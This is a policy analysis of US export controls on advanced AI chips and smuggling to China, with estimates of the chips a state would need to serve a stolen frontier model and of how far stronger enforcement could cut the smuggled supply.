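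The rule also puts pressure on governments that tolerate evasion. When officials review an application for one of the five countries, they consider how well its export controls work and how closely it cooperates with BIS. A Malaysian data centre that wants Blackwell chips therefore has a commercial interest in Malaysia enforcing its own permit rule. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The threat of refusal is credible only if BIS is willing to refuse licences for countries where American companies also do business, and the exemption for those companies makes refusal easier.

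The rule also restricts chips for data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides such customers with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Data centres that already rent out that much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt.

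Exporters must also find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them, and must tell the buyer that certain later changes of use will need permission. A&O Shearman calls a refusal to provide this information a red flag that the exporter has to resolve before shipping, while Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the rule as presuming, after a refusal, that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. On either reading, a seller can no longer rely on a signed promise from the buyer. However, more paperwork would not have stopped the insiders who allegedly helped to produce false documents in the Supermicro case.

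Whether the rule slows the trade will depend heavily on BIS's staff, who must read the applications from five countries, check foreign owners and study the monthly reports on top of their existing work. The rule allowed shipments already under way to arrive without a new licence until 19 December 2026. BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027, so some details may change.

BIS has also tried to strengthen its legal position on past sales. In the preamble, it says that its 2023 requirement for sales "for" a Chinese-headquartered company always covered cases where such a company was the direct or indirect purchaser, or used most of the computing power remotely. Holland & Knight report that BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to disclose it voluntarily. On this reading, exports to an intermediary such as Megaspeed could have been illegal even if every chip stayed in Malaysia,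 as long as a Chinese company indirectly bought the hardware or was its main user. A loan from an Alibaba subsidiary would not be enough to prove either. A defendant would also argue that nobody could have willfully broken a requirement that BIS had to clarify three years later, so BIS's reading is more likely to support a civil fine than a conviction.

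## How many chips it takes to serve a stolen frontier model

The number of chips a state would need to run a stolen frontier AI model depends on how much memory the model fills and how fast the chips generate text. Running a few thousand agents would take roughly 2,000 Hopper chips, less than 0.2 percent of China's computing capacity at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Serving hundreds of millions of people could take anywhere from a few percent of that capacity to more than all of it.

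The leading developers of closed models don't publish their models' sizes. The best stand-in is V4 Pro, an open model that DeepSeek released in April 2026, because its size is public and several groups have measured how it runs. A stolen frontier model may well be larger, so the estimates below also cover one that takes five times as much compute to run.

### Memory for one copy

The number of chips needed to hold one copy of a model is the number of parameters (the weights) times the bytes per parameter, divided by the memory per chip. At 8 bits, a parameter takes one byte, so a model with 1.05 trillion parameters fills about 1.05 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes 14 H100s. Each copy therefore takes two eight-chip servers, which leaves about 230 gigabytes for everything else.

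V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and would need 20 H100s at 8 bits per parameter. But DeepSeek stores most of the parameters at 4 bits, so the download is only about 865 gigabytes, according to Nvidia's set-up guide, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*. The table's chip specifications come from GMI Cloud, which rents out GPUs, and from the benchmark page *NVIDIA H20 (8x)*, which lists 760 gigabytes of memory for an eight-chip H20 server.

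| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for 1.05 trillion parameters at 8 bits | Chips for V4 Pro as downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 14 | 11 |
| H20 | 95 GB | 12 | 10 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 8 | 7 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 6 | 5 |

These are minimums, because the model also needs working memory. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of each request and the number of requests the server handles at once.

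Nvidia limits V4 Pro to 86,016 tokens per request on an eight-chip H200 server because the server doesn't have enough memory for more. Eight B200s can handle about a million tokens. The limit matters for agents, which keep adding tool results and earlier steps to their context and often exceed 100,000 tokens. An operator with only H200s would have to drop part of the history or spread the model over more chips.

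V4 Pro has an unusually compact KV cache. Its design cuts the cache 50-fold at a context of a million tokens, according to Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*. Even so, in Nvidia's set-up for a later version of the model, the cache holds only about three requests of that length, and the first word of an answer takes minutes to arrive. A stolen model with a less compact cache would need more chips to serve the same number of users.

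### How fast the chips generate text

The chips need enough memory to run the model at all, and their throughput, the number of tokens they generate per second, limits how many people or agents can use it. V4 Pro is a "mixture of experts", so each token passes through only part of the network, about 49 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a chip would have to read 49 gigabytes of memory for every token. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, enough for about 68 tokens a second if it handled one request at a time.

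Operators can serve a model much more efficiently by processing many requests together, so that one read of the weights serves several users. But different tokens need different experts, so a single server may not have enough requests to use every expert fully. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that operators therefore spread the experts across several servers and send each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs.

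Spare memory is very valuable here because it lets a chip hold more requests at once. The H100 and H200 have the same rated speed, but in a test running DeepSeek's R1 model at 50 tokens per second for each user, the H200 produced 982 tokens per second per chip (SemiAnalysis, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*) and the H100 produced 74 (SemiAnalysis, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*). At the slower speeds per user that maximise total output, the H200's lead shrinks to about two to one.

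The best public record of a large working service is DeepSeek's disclosure from early 2025. In 24 hours, its V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). A summary by the blogger yfgit2012 (2025) says the service used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800s. That is about 1,800 chips, each generating about 1,070 tokens per second for around 50 users at a time.

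Outsiders soon came close to DeepSeek's efficiency. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that a DeepSeek server generated 14,800 tokens per second, and LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 per server across 96 H100s with open-source software. The test conditions differed, but a state would evidently not need DeepSeek's engineers to run Hopper chips efficiently.

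Agents put a heavier load on chips than chats do. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays coding sessions of up to 200 turns, with an average of about 27,000 tokens per request. The benchmark measures how many agents a system can run at once without falling below a set speed. Nvidia reports 1.4 V4 Pro agents per H200 at 30 tokens per second, and 57.5 per GB300, a Blackwell chip that comes in racks of 72, at the same speed.

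That is a 41-fold difference between two chips whose rated 8-bit speeds differ by a factor of about 2.4. Part of the gap is real, because a rack links 72 chips closely enough for the model's experts to exchange data quickly, and Blackwell chips can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers. But Nvidia, which wants to sell the newer product, tuned the Blackwell set-up itself. Artificial Analysis configured the H200s and warns that they may have more room for improvement.

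A separate test suggests that the H200 figure is at least the right order of magnitude. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T* gives 370 tokens per second per H200 for a later version of the model. If that total, like the one for R1, includes about eight tokens read for each token written, the chip writes about 41 tokens per second. Running 1.4 agents at 30 tokens per second each would require 42.

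### Three levels of use

The estimates below cover three users of a stolen model:

- A security service runs 3,000 agents at once, for example to look for flaws in software.
- A laboratory runs 30,000 research agents at once.
- A public service has 300 million users a day, each of whom receives 5,000 tokens, including any hidden reasoning.

The agents run around the clock at 30 tokens per second, with contexts as long as those in the benchmark. The public service generates 1.5 trillion tokens a day, an average of about 17 million per second, and needs enough chips to handle a peak of twice that rate. The estimate does not include spare machines.

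The results depend most on how many tokens each chip can generate and how much compute the stolen model needs compared with V4 Pro. The table shows results for different values of both. All figures are in H100 equivalents (H100e), with an H200 counted as 1 and a GB300 as 2.4.

| Use | Hopper (H200) | Hopper, model five times as costly | Blackwell racks (GB300) | Blackwell racks, model five times as costly |
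|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 agents | 2,100 | 11,000 | 130 | 630 |
| 30,000 agents | 21,000 | 107,000 | 1,300 | 6,300 |
| 300 million people, requests as heavy as an agent's | 830,000 | 4.1 million | 48,000 | 240,000 |
| 300 million people, chats at DeepSeek's 2025 rate | 32,000 | 160,000 | Not estimated | Not estimated |

The last row is based on V3 and R1, which are smaller than V4 Pro, running on H800s, which have the same rated speed as H100s. Moving the same number of users from short chats to agent-style work on a larger model raises the number of chips needed about 26-fold.

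The H200 figures for agents, 2,100 and 21,000 chips, are probably too high for a state with engineers who can tune the service carefully. DeepSeek's service handled around 50 users per chip in 2025, partly because the model was smaller and the requests were shorter, but also because it spread the work over many servers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for a carefully tuned agent service on Hopper chips.

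### China's chips without the smuggled ones

Excluding smuggled chips, China had about 1.2 to 1.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates. On the Hopper figures, the security service would need 0.2 to 0.9 percent of that amount, and the laboratory 2 to 9 percent. Chats for 300 million people would take 3 to 13 percent. Agent-style requests from the same number of people would take about two-thirds of it with a model like V4 Pro, and more than three times the total if the model needed five times as much compute.

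These percentages are rough. Epoch AI cautions that its H100e conversions are most accurate for training, and few of the legal and domestic chips are as good at serving as an H200. China's capacity to serve the model depends on how many chips of each type it has and how well each type would run the model.

The H20 is the most useful of the legal imports. China bought about 1.5 million of them, along with 116,000 H800s and 121,000 A800s, according to ChinaTalk. The H20's low H100e rating understates its value for serving, where ChinaTalk calls it arguably better than the H100. Even if an H20 could run only a quarter as many agents as an H200, the laboratory would need about 86,000 H20s, or 6 percent of those China bought, and the security service would need fewer than 9,000.

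The H20's weakness is reading long prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Agents save much of that work by reusing the KV cache from earlier turns. An operator can also send the prompts to faster chips, such as H800s, and use H20s only to generate the output. This split is already common in large services.

Huawei's Ascend chips are the other large source. ChinaTalk counts about 650,000 of the 910C and 600,000 of the weaker 910B. DeepSeek researchers concluded that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100, according to *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (2025) from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one Ascend site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e. Even if its chips fall as far short of their rated speed as the 910C seems to, the site would have about three times the capacity the laboratory needs.

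Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and older chips are both less suitable than their numbers suggest. To use the rented chips, a state would have to copy stolen weights into another company's data centre, where the operator or a foreign investigator might find them. Older chips can be too slow for some tasks. SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* lists no H200 results at or above 66 tokens per second per user. An agency that needed very fast agents, for instance to respond to a network's defenders as they react, would have good reason to want Blackwells.

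### Moving the model to other chips

To run stolen weights, a thief also needs software that reproduces the model's architecture, the exact sequence of calculations that uses those weights. If the theft didn't include that software, engineers would have to reconstruct it. They would then have to convert the weights to a number format that their chips support, write fast routines for any unusual operations, divide the model among the chips, and check that the outputs are still correct.

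This can be difficult even with an open model like V4 Pro, whose developer publishes the architecture. On the first day, V4 Pro generated only one or two tokens per second for each user on AMD's MI355X, a competitor to Nvidia's chips, and the original number format did not work. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's engineers raised the throughput more than 100-fold within 26 days, mostly by replacing general-purpose code with routines written for the chip.

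Errors can also be hard to notice. One of Nvidia's programs for serving models contained a routine built for a layer width of 4,096, while V4 Pro's is 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that was blocking the model, and for more than a week the program ran on its default settings without crashing but produced faulty text. A thief who made a similar mistake might conclude that the stolen model itself was poor. Comparing its answers with those from the developer's public service would help the thief catch the problem.

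Huawei's chips ran V4 Pro from the first day, and DeepSeek has used them for part of its official service since then. In 2025, only Nvidia's software worked on the first day for V3 and R1, so Huawei has improved quickly. But DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Ascend chips in mind. A stolen American model would not have been designed for them, and Huawei's engineers would have no help from its developer. Software for Chinese chips also tends to be buggy, unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI.

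All this would probably delay a state by weeks or months, and its first version might be inefficient. That is a smaller obstacle than a shortage of chips, because engineers have to solve the problem only once for each model and type of chip. About 1.5 million H20s are already in China, so the state could also start on Nvidia hardware and move to Ascends later.

### What the chips would otherwise do

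Chips that run a stolen model can't do anything else at the same time. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price that yfgit2012 uses for DeepSeek's H800s, 2,100 chips would cost about $37 million a year and 21,000 about $375 million. A government could afford either. The public service with agent-style requests would cost about $14.5 billion a year, and renting that many chips would push up the price.

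Depriving other users of these chips may matter more than the money. The laboratory's 21,000 chips are nearly 12 times as many as DeepSeek used to serve all its customers in early 2025. They could supply as many chip-hours as the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in under six days, so running the agents for a year would use as many chip-hours as about 67 such runs. ChinaTalk's estimates of Chinese companies' demand and available supply are roughly equal, which suggests that few good chips are idle.

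However, a stolen model can take over some of the work that existing models already do. A ministry or laboratory that runs a weaker Chinese model on 5,000 chips can load the stolen one onto the same machines and give up very little. Other users have to give up the most when the state wants many more agents than it runs now.

### Why computing capacity could still bind

The most obvious reason is that frontier models keep growing. At 8 bits, a model with 5 trillion parameters would need 63 H100s, or eight servers, to hold the weights of one copy. The computation used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to CFR. The cost of running a model doesn't rise in proportion, but developers can build much larger models than they could two years ago. Better software, however, reduces the number of chips needed. Shan and colleagues found that throughput on the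 B200 rose by about 1.7 times in the first six weeks after V4's release, on unchanged hardware.

Longer reasoning has a similar effect, but it doesn't show up in a count of agents. If a newer model writes ten times as many tokens for each problem, 30,000 agents solve only as many problems as 3,000 did before, unless the longer reasoning makes them more successful. Research agents also need chips to run the experiments they design. The 21,000 chips in the table cover only the text the agents write, and experiments in AI research could easily require more chips than that.

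The number of model copies a laboratory can run may be its largest advantage. A state that steals a model can have one as good as the original developer's, but the developer can run far more copies and test more ideas. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Based on the Institute for Progress' estimates for 2026, the American lead in new chips would be much larger still without exports or smuggling. Ten times as many agents probably don't produce ten times as many discoveries, because they duplicate one another's work and wait for the same experiments, but a tenfold lead would still be hard to overcome.

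The argument is much weaker for espionage or cyberattacks. A security service needs only enough AI agents for its own targets, regardless of how many its opponent has, and a few thousand working around the clock could do a great deal. Even if the stolen model needed ten times as much computing power to run as V4 Pro, 3,000 agents would need about 21,000 H100e, less than 2 percent of China's legal and domestic capacity.

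Large-scale use depends much more on Blackwells, and China has no legal source of them. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smugglers brought in roughly 140,000 in 2025. Most were probably in eight-chip servers, which are less efficient than full racks. In one early test, Shan and colleagues got up to five times better results from a Blackwell rack than from B200 servers. If each smuggled Blackwell could run a fifth as many agents as a GB300, they could run about 1.6 million agents on V4 Pro. All of China's legal and domestic capacity could run about 1.75 million at the H200's rate. This very rough comparison suggests that smuggled Blackwells could add far more to China's capacity for running agents than their share of H100e implies.

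## How far stronger enforcement could reduce the supply

Investigators learn of far more smuggled chips than they stop. Epoch AI's median guess for the detection rate is about a quarter. The interdiction rate, the share of attempted shipments stopped before they reach China, looks closer to 1 percent. Known seizures and failed exports come to roughly 3,400 H100e: at most 2,200 from the $50 million of GPUs seized in the Houston investigation, 130 in the Janford case and about 1,100 in Keelung. That is 1.2 percent of the 282,000 H100e in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversions, and 0.5 percent of its median estimate for the whole trade up to the end of 2025. Agents may stop shipments without announcing it, so the real rate could be several times higher, but it would still be low.

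An indictment can keep a network from sending more chips to China, but it does not recover the chips already there. Company-1, the customer in the Supermicro case, bought an average of about $24 million worth of servers a week, containing around 640 chips. If most of them went to China, each month of earlier exposure would have kept out up to 2,800 chips. In the American reseller cases, charges came between one and nearly four years after the alleged start of the scheme.

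### When smuggling stops paying

Suppose a smuggler buys servers at a cost of c, resells them in China at m times that cost, and loses a share s of them to seizures. The sales bring in (1 − s) × m × c, and the profit disappears when that equals c, which happens at:

s = 1 − 1/m

A smuggler who resells hardware at 1.5 times its cost breaks even when agents seize 33 percent of it. The break-even seizure rate is 50 percent at twice the cost and 80 percent at five times. Freight, brokers and false paperwork lower the rate. If they add 20 percent to the smuggler's costs, the rate for resale at twice the hardware price falls from 50 to 40 percent.

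Long prison sentences should deter small dealers much more than the large operations that supply most of the chips, because the penalty depends little on how many servers a smuggler moves, while the profit grows with each one. A trader who buys 100 servers at $550,000 each and sells them for double makes $55 million. If he sees a 10 percent chance of a prison term that he would pay $50 million to avoid, the risk is equivalent to a $5 million expense, and the share of servers he can lose to seizure and still break even falls only from 50 to 45 percent. For a trader with ten servers, the same risk lowers that share to about 5 percent. However, a large scheme needs more people and leaves more records, so the chance of a conviction probably rises with its size. Dealers in Shenzhen and Anhui don't face this risk unless they travel abroad.

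Stronger enforcement would work less well against a state buyer, because it can pay more. A security service would need about 33 eight-chip B300 servers to run 3,000 agents, on the previous section's rough assumption that a smuggled Blackwell runs a fifth as many agents as one in a full rack. Those servers would cost $18 million at American prices and about $112 million at the highest price quoted in Shenzhen in November 2026. That price might deter a start-up, but probably not an intelligence agency. If the agency were willing to pay ten times the American price, smugglers could lose up to 90 percent of their shipments and still break even. The state could also take machines from companies that already own them, which border enforcement could not prevent.

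### Grey-market prices in 2026

The price of a B300 server in China rose at least fivefold in about a year. The table uses an American price of $500,000 for late 2025 and $550,000 after that.

| Date | Price in China | Multiple of US price | Break-even seizure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | 1.1 | 12% |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | 1.8 | 45% |
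| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) | 2 | 50% |
| September 2026 | $2 million | 3.6 | 73% |
| November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | 5.5 to 6.2 | 82 to 84% |

In late 2025, sellers charged 14 percent more than the American price, so they can't have expected to lose more than about an eighth of their goods, unless they were buying well below the list price. That fits an interdiction rate of around 1 percent.

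The four industry sources in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report from April 2026, said prices rose most sharply after the March prosecution of Supermicro's co-founder. They also blamed strong demand and uncertainty over H200 exports. In June, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the price of servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled, to as much as $82,000. Traders blamed both the American crackdown and a freeze by Chinese customs, so Beijing caused some of the shortage. Buyers had begun to repurpose gaming chips. Even the price of a workstation card, the RTX 6000 Pro, rose from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000, according to *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* (Thubron).

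*Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the November prices come from Washington Post reporters who visited Shenzhen's electronics market, where the servers were still openly on offer. According to The Insider's *WP*, one dealer said that the price had been $2 million two months earlier, and that demand would become very weak if the price went much higher. These are asking prices, and nobody seems to know how many servers sold at them.

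It is hard to infer from prices how many servers are arriving, because Chinese AI companies' demand grew very fast. Morgan Stanley, cited by The Standard, found that three of these companies processed six to seven times as many tokens in February and March as in December. Growth in demand alone could have doubled prices with just as many servers coming in. If demand had stayed the same and buyers' total spending didn't change with the price, a doubled price would mean that half as many servers were arriving. The American price rose only about 10 percent between late 2025 and April, which rules out a worldwide shortage as the main cause.

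The 2026 cases probably reduced supply, given the timing and the traders' own accounts. But a markup of five or six times also gives new smugglers a reason to enter the trade, since they now need to get only about one server in five through to cover the cost of the hardware. Nobody has reported seizures anywhere near large enough to explain that markup, so it probably reflects a shortage of people who have access to the servers and are willing to take the legal risk. If so, the price may fall again once new networks find suppliers.

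### Location verification and the Chip Security Act

Smugglers have beaten inspections with relabelled machines and, allegedly, with dummies. A reply from the chip itself is much harder to fake. In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go both ways, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away. Relaying the message through another computer only adds delay, which makes the chip look further away, so a smuggler would have to extract the key to cheat.

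A chip that is switched off or disconnected can't respond, though, so the check is only useful if a long failure to respond has consequences. In the Supermicro case, the dummy servers could not have signed a response, and the real ones would have stopped responding as soon as Company-1 repacked them. If Supermicro had been required to stop selling until the machines came online, it would have lost track of a few weeks' shipments rather than two years' worth. Such checks could also have shown within days whether Megaspeed still had its 50,000 missing chips. They would have done little about hardware that never left its boxes, like the pallets seized in New Jersey, unless the seller set a deadline for the first response.

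The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Ping-based signals are the strictest option in the draft. Facility inspections and company attestations would also count, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The law's effect would depend heavily on which option is used, because an attestation from Company-1 would have been worthless. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

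As of 4 December 2026 the bill was not law. The Senate had included it and two other bills on chip exports in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to keep all three in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Shortly before that agreement became public, the head of an advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65 percent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). That estimate now looks low, given the agreement and the fact that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the bill passes, the Commerce Department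 will still have to write the requirement, which would have little effect on chips already in China.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm this, but its behaviour since then supports his account. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

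Fleet Intelligence is weaker than a check built into the chip. It is a small program on the customer's server that sends hardware data to an Nvidia cloud service, and it has no GPS or remote off switch, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. It uses communication delays to assess location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the program covers more than 100,000 GPUs, equal to about 2 percent of the four to five million AI chips the company expected to make in 2025 alone. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It also requires only neoclouds to use the program, so the rule would have applied to Megaspeed but not to a reseller like Earthmade.

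The software is free, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of what a legal mandate would cost chipmakers. Lost trust may be a larger problem, since some foreign buyers won't want an American company to know where their machines are. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page, responds that companies rather than the government would do the verifying, and that offline sites could use audits. The group also argues that tracking would let BIS approve more exports, because it would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and large-scale diversion. That seems right for honest buyers in Malaysia, who currently face longer waits because of other people's smuggling.

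### Certified distributors and carriers

To control the physical route chips take, Harithas proposes that BIS certify the distributors that may sell them and that sellers use preapproved logistics companies, named at the point of sale. Digital waybills would replace paper ones. If a shipment didn't arrive within a set time, the carrier would have to tell BIS, which could send an inspector. Harithas also wants regional units that combine BIS staff with customs officers from each country.

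This would have hindered the small resellers most. ALX and Earthmade allegedly shipped to freight companies and shell buyers in Southeast Asia, and a certified carrier would have had to confirm the actual delivery. In the Houston case, a waybill created when the chips were sold would have contradicted the export papers that called them "adapters". The Supermicro scheme would have passed, at least at first, because Company-1 did receive its servers before its own logistics firm repacked them. To catch that, the system would have to track every later move, including those by Thai or Malaysian carriers that BIS can't easily punish.

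Certification would mostly burden small distributors, which might struggle to get certified, and buyers, who would have fewer carriers to choose from. Nvidia and other American companies said in 2024 that they could not control the whole distribution chain. Certification partly addresses this, because each company would be responsible only for its own handover. A more serious objection is that a certificate can be bought or abused. Brian Raymond, the alleged supplier in the Janford case, was known in the legitimate industry and might well have qualified.

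### Rewards for informants

Many people knew about the largest schemes before the authorities did. Grunewald and Fist recommend paying people who report smuggling, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does with whistleblowers, who receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to. The commission's programme has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion. Grunewald and Fist would also let people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. Senators from both parties introduced a whistleblower bill in April 2025.

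In the Supermicro case, the maximum civil fine on the $510 million of allegedly diverted servers would be about $1 billion, and a whistleblower's reward would be $100 million to $300 million. A reward of that size might have persuaded the worried executive who wrote to Liaw, or someone on the compliance staff, to go to the government while the servers were still being shipped. Singapore's investigation began with an anonymous tip, apparently without any reward.

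The programme should cost the government little, since it pays only out of money it collects. But a shell company with an empty bank account can't pay a penalty, so an informant against ALX might have received almost nothing. BIS would also need people to sort the good tips from the bad. Companies tend to object that large rewards encourage staff to bypass internal compliance, but that is not very persuasive in a case where senior managers allegedly overrode the compliance department. Of all the proposals, this one probably offers the most for the money.

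### More inspectors

The White House asked for $313 million for BIS in the 2026 financial year, up from $191 million, and Grunewald and Fist urged Congress to grant it. They estimate that the smugglers in three reported cases made about $140 million in profit, compared with BIS's $55 million budget for export enforcement. If the extra $122 million a year reduced the 2025 flow by only a tenth, it would cost around $2,500 for each H100e kept out, or roughly a tenth of the chip's price. The true cost per chip would be higher because BIS would also spend some of the money on enforcing controls on other goods, but it still looks cheap.

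More inspectors would have helped most clearly in the Megaspeed case. They could have visited the Malaysian data centres, where most of the company's servers were supposed to be, rather than only the Singapore office. More visits might not have exposed the Supermicro scheme sooner, because the smugglers prepared for the checks they knew about. Random checks at short notice would be harder to prepare for, but host governments would have to agree to them. Grunewald and Fist also want US intelligence agencies to make chip smuggling a priority and pass leads to BIS. That could matter more than the number of inspectors, since agents in the Houston case found most of the shipments they stopped by tracing a buyer and talking to people.

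### Duties on server makers

Unlike inspectors, server makers already have the order, the serial numbers and a sales team that knows the customer. Grunewald and Fist propose that chip companies and their distributors carry out stricter checks, impose the same checks on firms they sell to, and report to BIS on what they did. They also suggest that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership. The November 2026 licensing rule does part of this for five countries.

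Requiring sellers to prove that a buyer has space for the servers would have targeted the weakest part of the Supermicro scheme. Company-1 allegedly lacked that space and relied on false leases, which a seller could check with the landlord and the electricity supplier. The person responsible for the check would have to be someone the sales department can't overrule, because otherwise a future general manager could choose another friendly auditor.

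Sellers sometimes report their own customers. The French-owned server maker 2CRSi told shareholders in November 2026 that it had received a grand jury subpoena about a customer it had already reported, according to CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*. The article links 2CRSi to Greg Lui of Earthmade, who has pleaded not guilty. Nobody has accused 2CRSi of wrongdoing.

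Sellers object mainly to the delay. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed proper screening now faced another layer of compliance, and that the rules risked "vilifying an entire region". He added that he was all for the extra compliance if it got products into the right hands. Delay does harm buyers, but it does less harm to those who can show the seller a finished data centre.

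### What halving the flow would do

If these measures together halved the smuggled flow, which Epoch AI estimates at about 480,000 H100e in 2025, they would keep about 240,000 H100e a year out of China. That is about 12 percent of the 1.9 to 2 million H100e in the country at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's interval for the year is wide, so the reduction could be anywhere from 95,000 to 645,000 H100e.

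How much this matters depends on how fast China's other supply grows. CFR gives a range of figures for Chinese production. The slow-growth case in the table below holds production in 2026 and 2027 at the Commerce Department's 2025 figure of 200,000 Chinese AI chips a year, which adds about 310,000 H100e. The fast-growth case uses CFR's median case for Huawei, one million chips in 2026 and two million in 2027. This adds about 1.65 million H100e, counting a 910C as 0.77 H100e and the newer Ascend 950 as 0.5. Both cases leave out new legal imports and assume that no chips wear out.

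The percentages are the share of China's total stock at the end of 2027 that each use of a stolen model would take up, based on the Hopper figures in the previous section. The lower number is for a model like DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and the higher one is for a model that needs five times as much compute to run.

| | Slow growth, 2025 flow continues | Slow growth, flow halved | Fast growth, 2025 flow continues | Fast growth, flow halved |
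|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock, H100e | 3.2 million | 2.7 million | 4.5 million | 4.0 million |
| 3,000 agents | 0.07–0.3% | 0.08–0.4% | 0.05–0.2% | 0.05–0.3% |
| 30,000 agents | 0.7–3.4% | 0.8–4.0% | 0.5–2.4% | 0.5–2.7% |
| Chats for 300 million people | 1.0–5.0% | 1.2–5.9% | 0.7–3.5% | 0.8–4.0% |
| Agent-style requests for 300 million people | 26–129% | 31–152% | 18–91% | 21–102% |

Halving the flow of smuggled chips would make almost no difference to the security service or the laboratory. Stopping all smuggling from the start of 2026 would not either, since the laboratory would still need only 5 percent of the stock in the worst case.

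Stronger enforcement could delay the public service. If the government gave the service a fifth of the country's chips, China would need about 4.15 million H100e in total to handle agent-style requests on a model like V4 Pro. With slow growth, it would reach that total in mid-2029 if smuggling continued at the 2025 rate, and in the second half of 2031 if smuggling halved, a delay of about two years. With fast growth, halving smuggling would cause a delay of only about four months, from autumn 2027 to early 2028.

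Measuring smuggled chips in H100e probably understates how much enforcement would reduce the number of agents China could run, because so many of the chips are Blackwells, which run more agents per H100e. On the previous section's very rough figures, the Blackwells in half of the 2025 smuggled flow could run about 800,000 agents, roughly a fifth of what all the chips in China at the end of 2025 could run. This is a reason for enforcement to target Blackwell servers first.

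### Where the demand would go

Buyers who can't get smuggled chips may turn to others, and licensed H200s would be the easiest replacement. According to The Insider, the Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies in the first months of 2026, including two companies linked to the military. If those were all H200s, they would provide more than twice the 240,000 H100e that halving the smuggling would keep out. But approved chips may not all be delivered, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped selling licensed H200s. Licensed sales seem mostly halted for now, but the US and Chinese governments could allow them to resume. CFR considers a case in which Nvidia exports three million H200s in a year, over 12 times as many as halving the smuggling would keep out.

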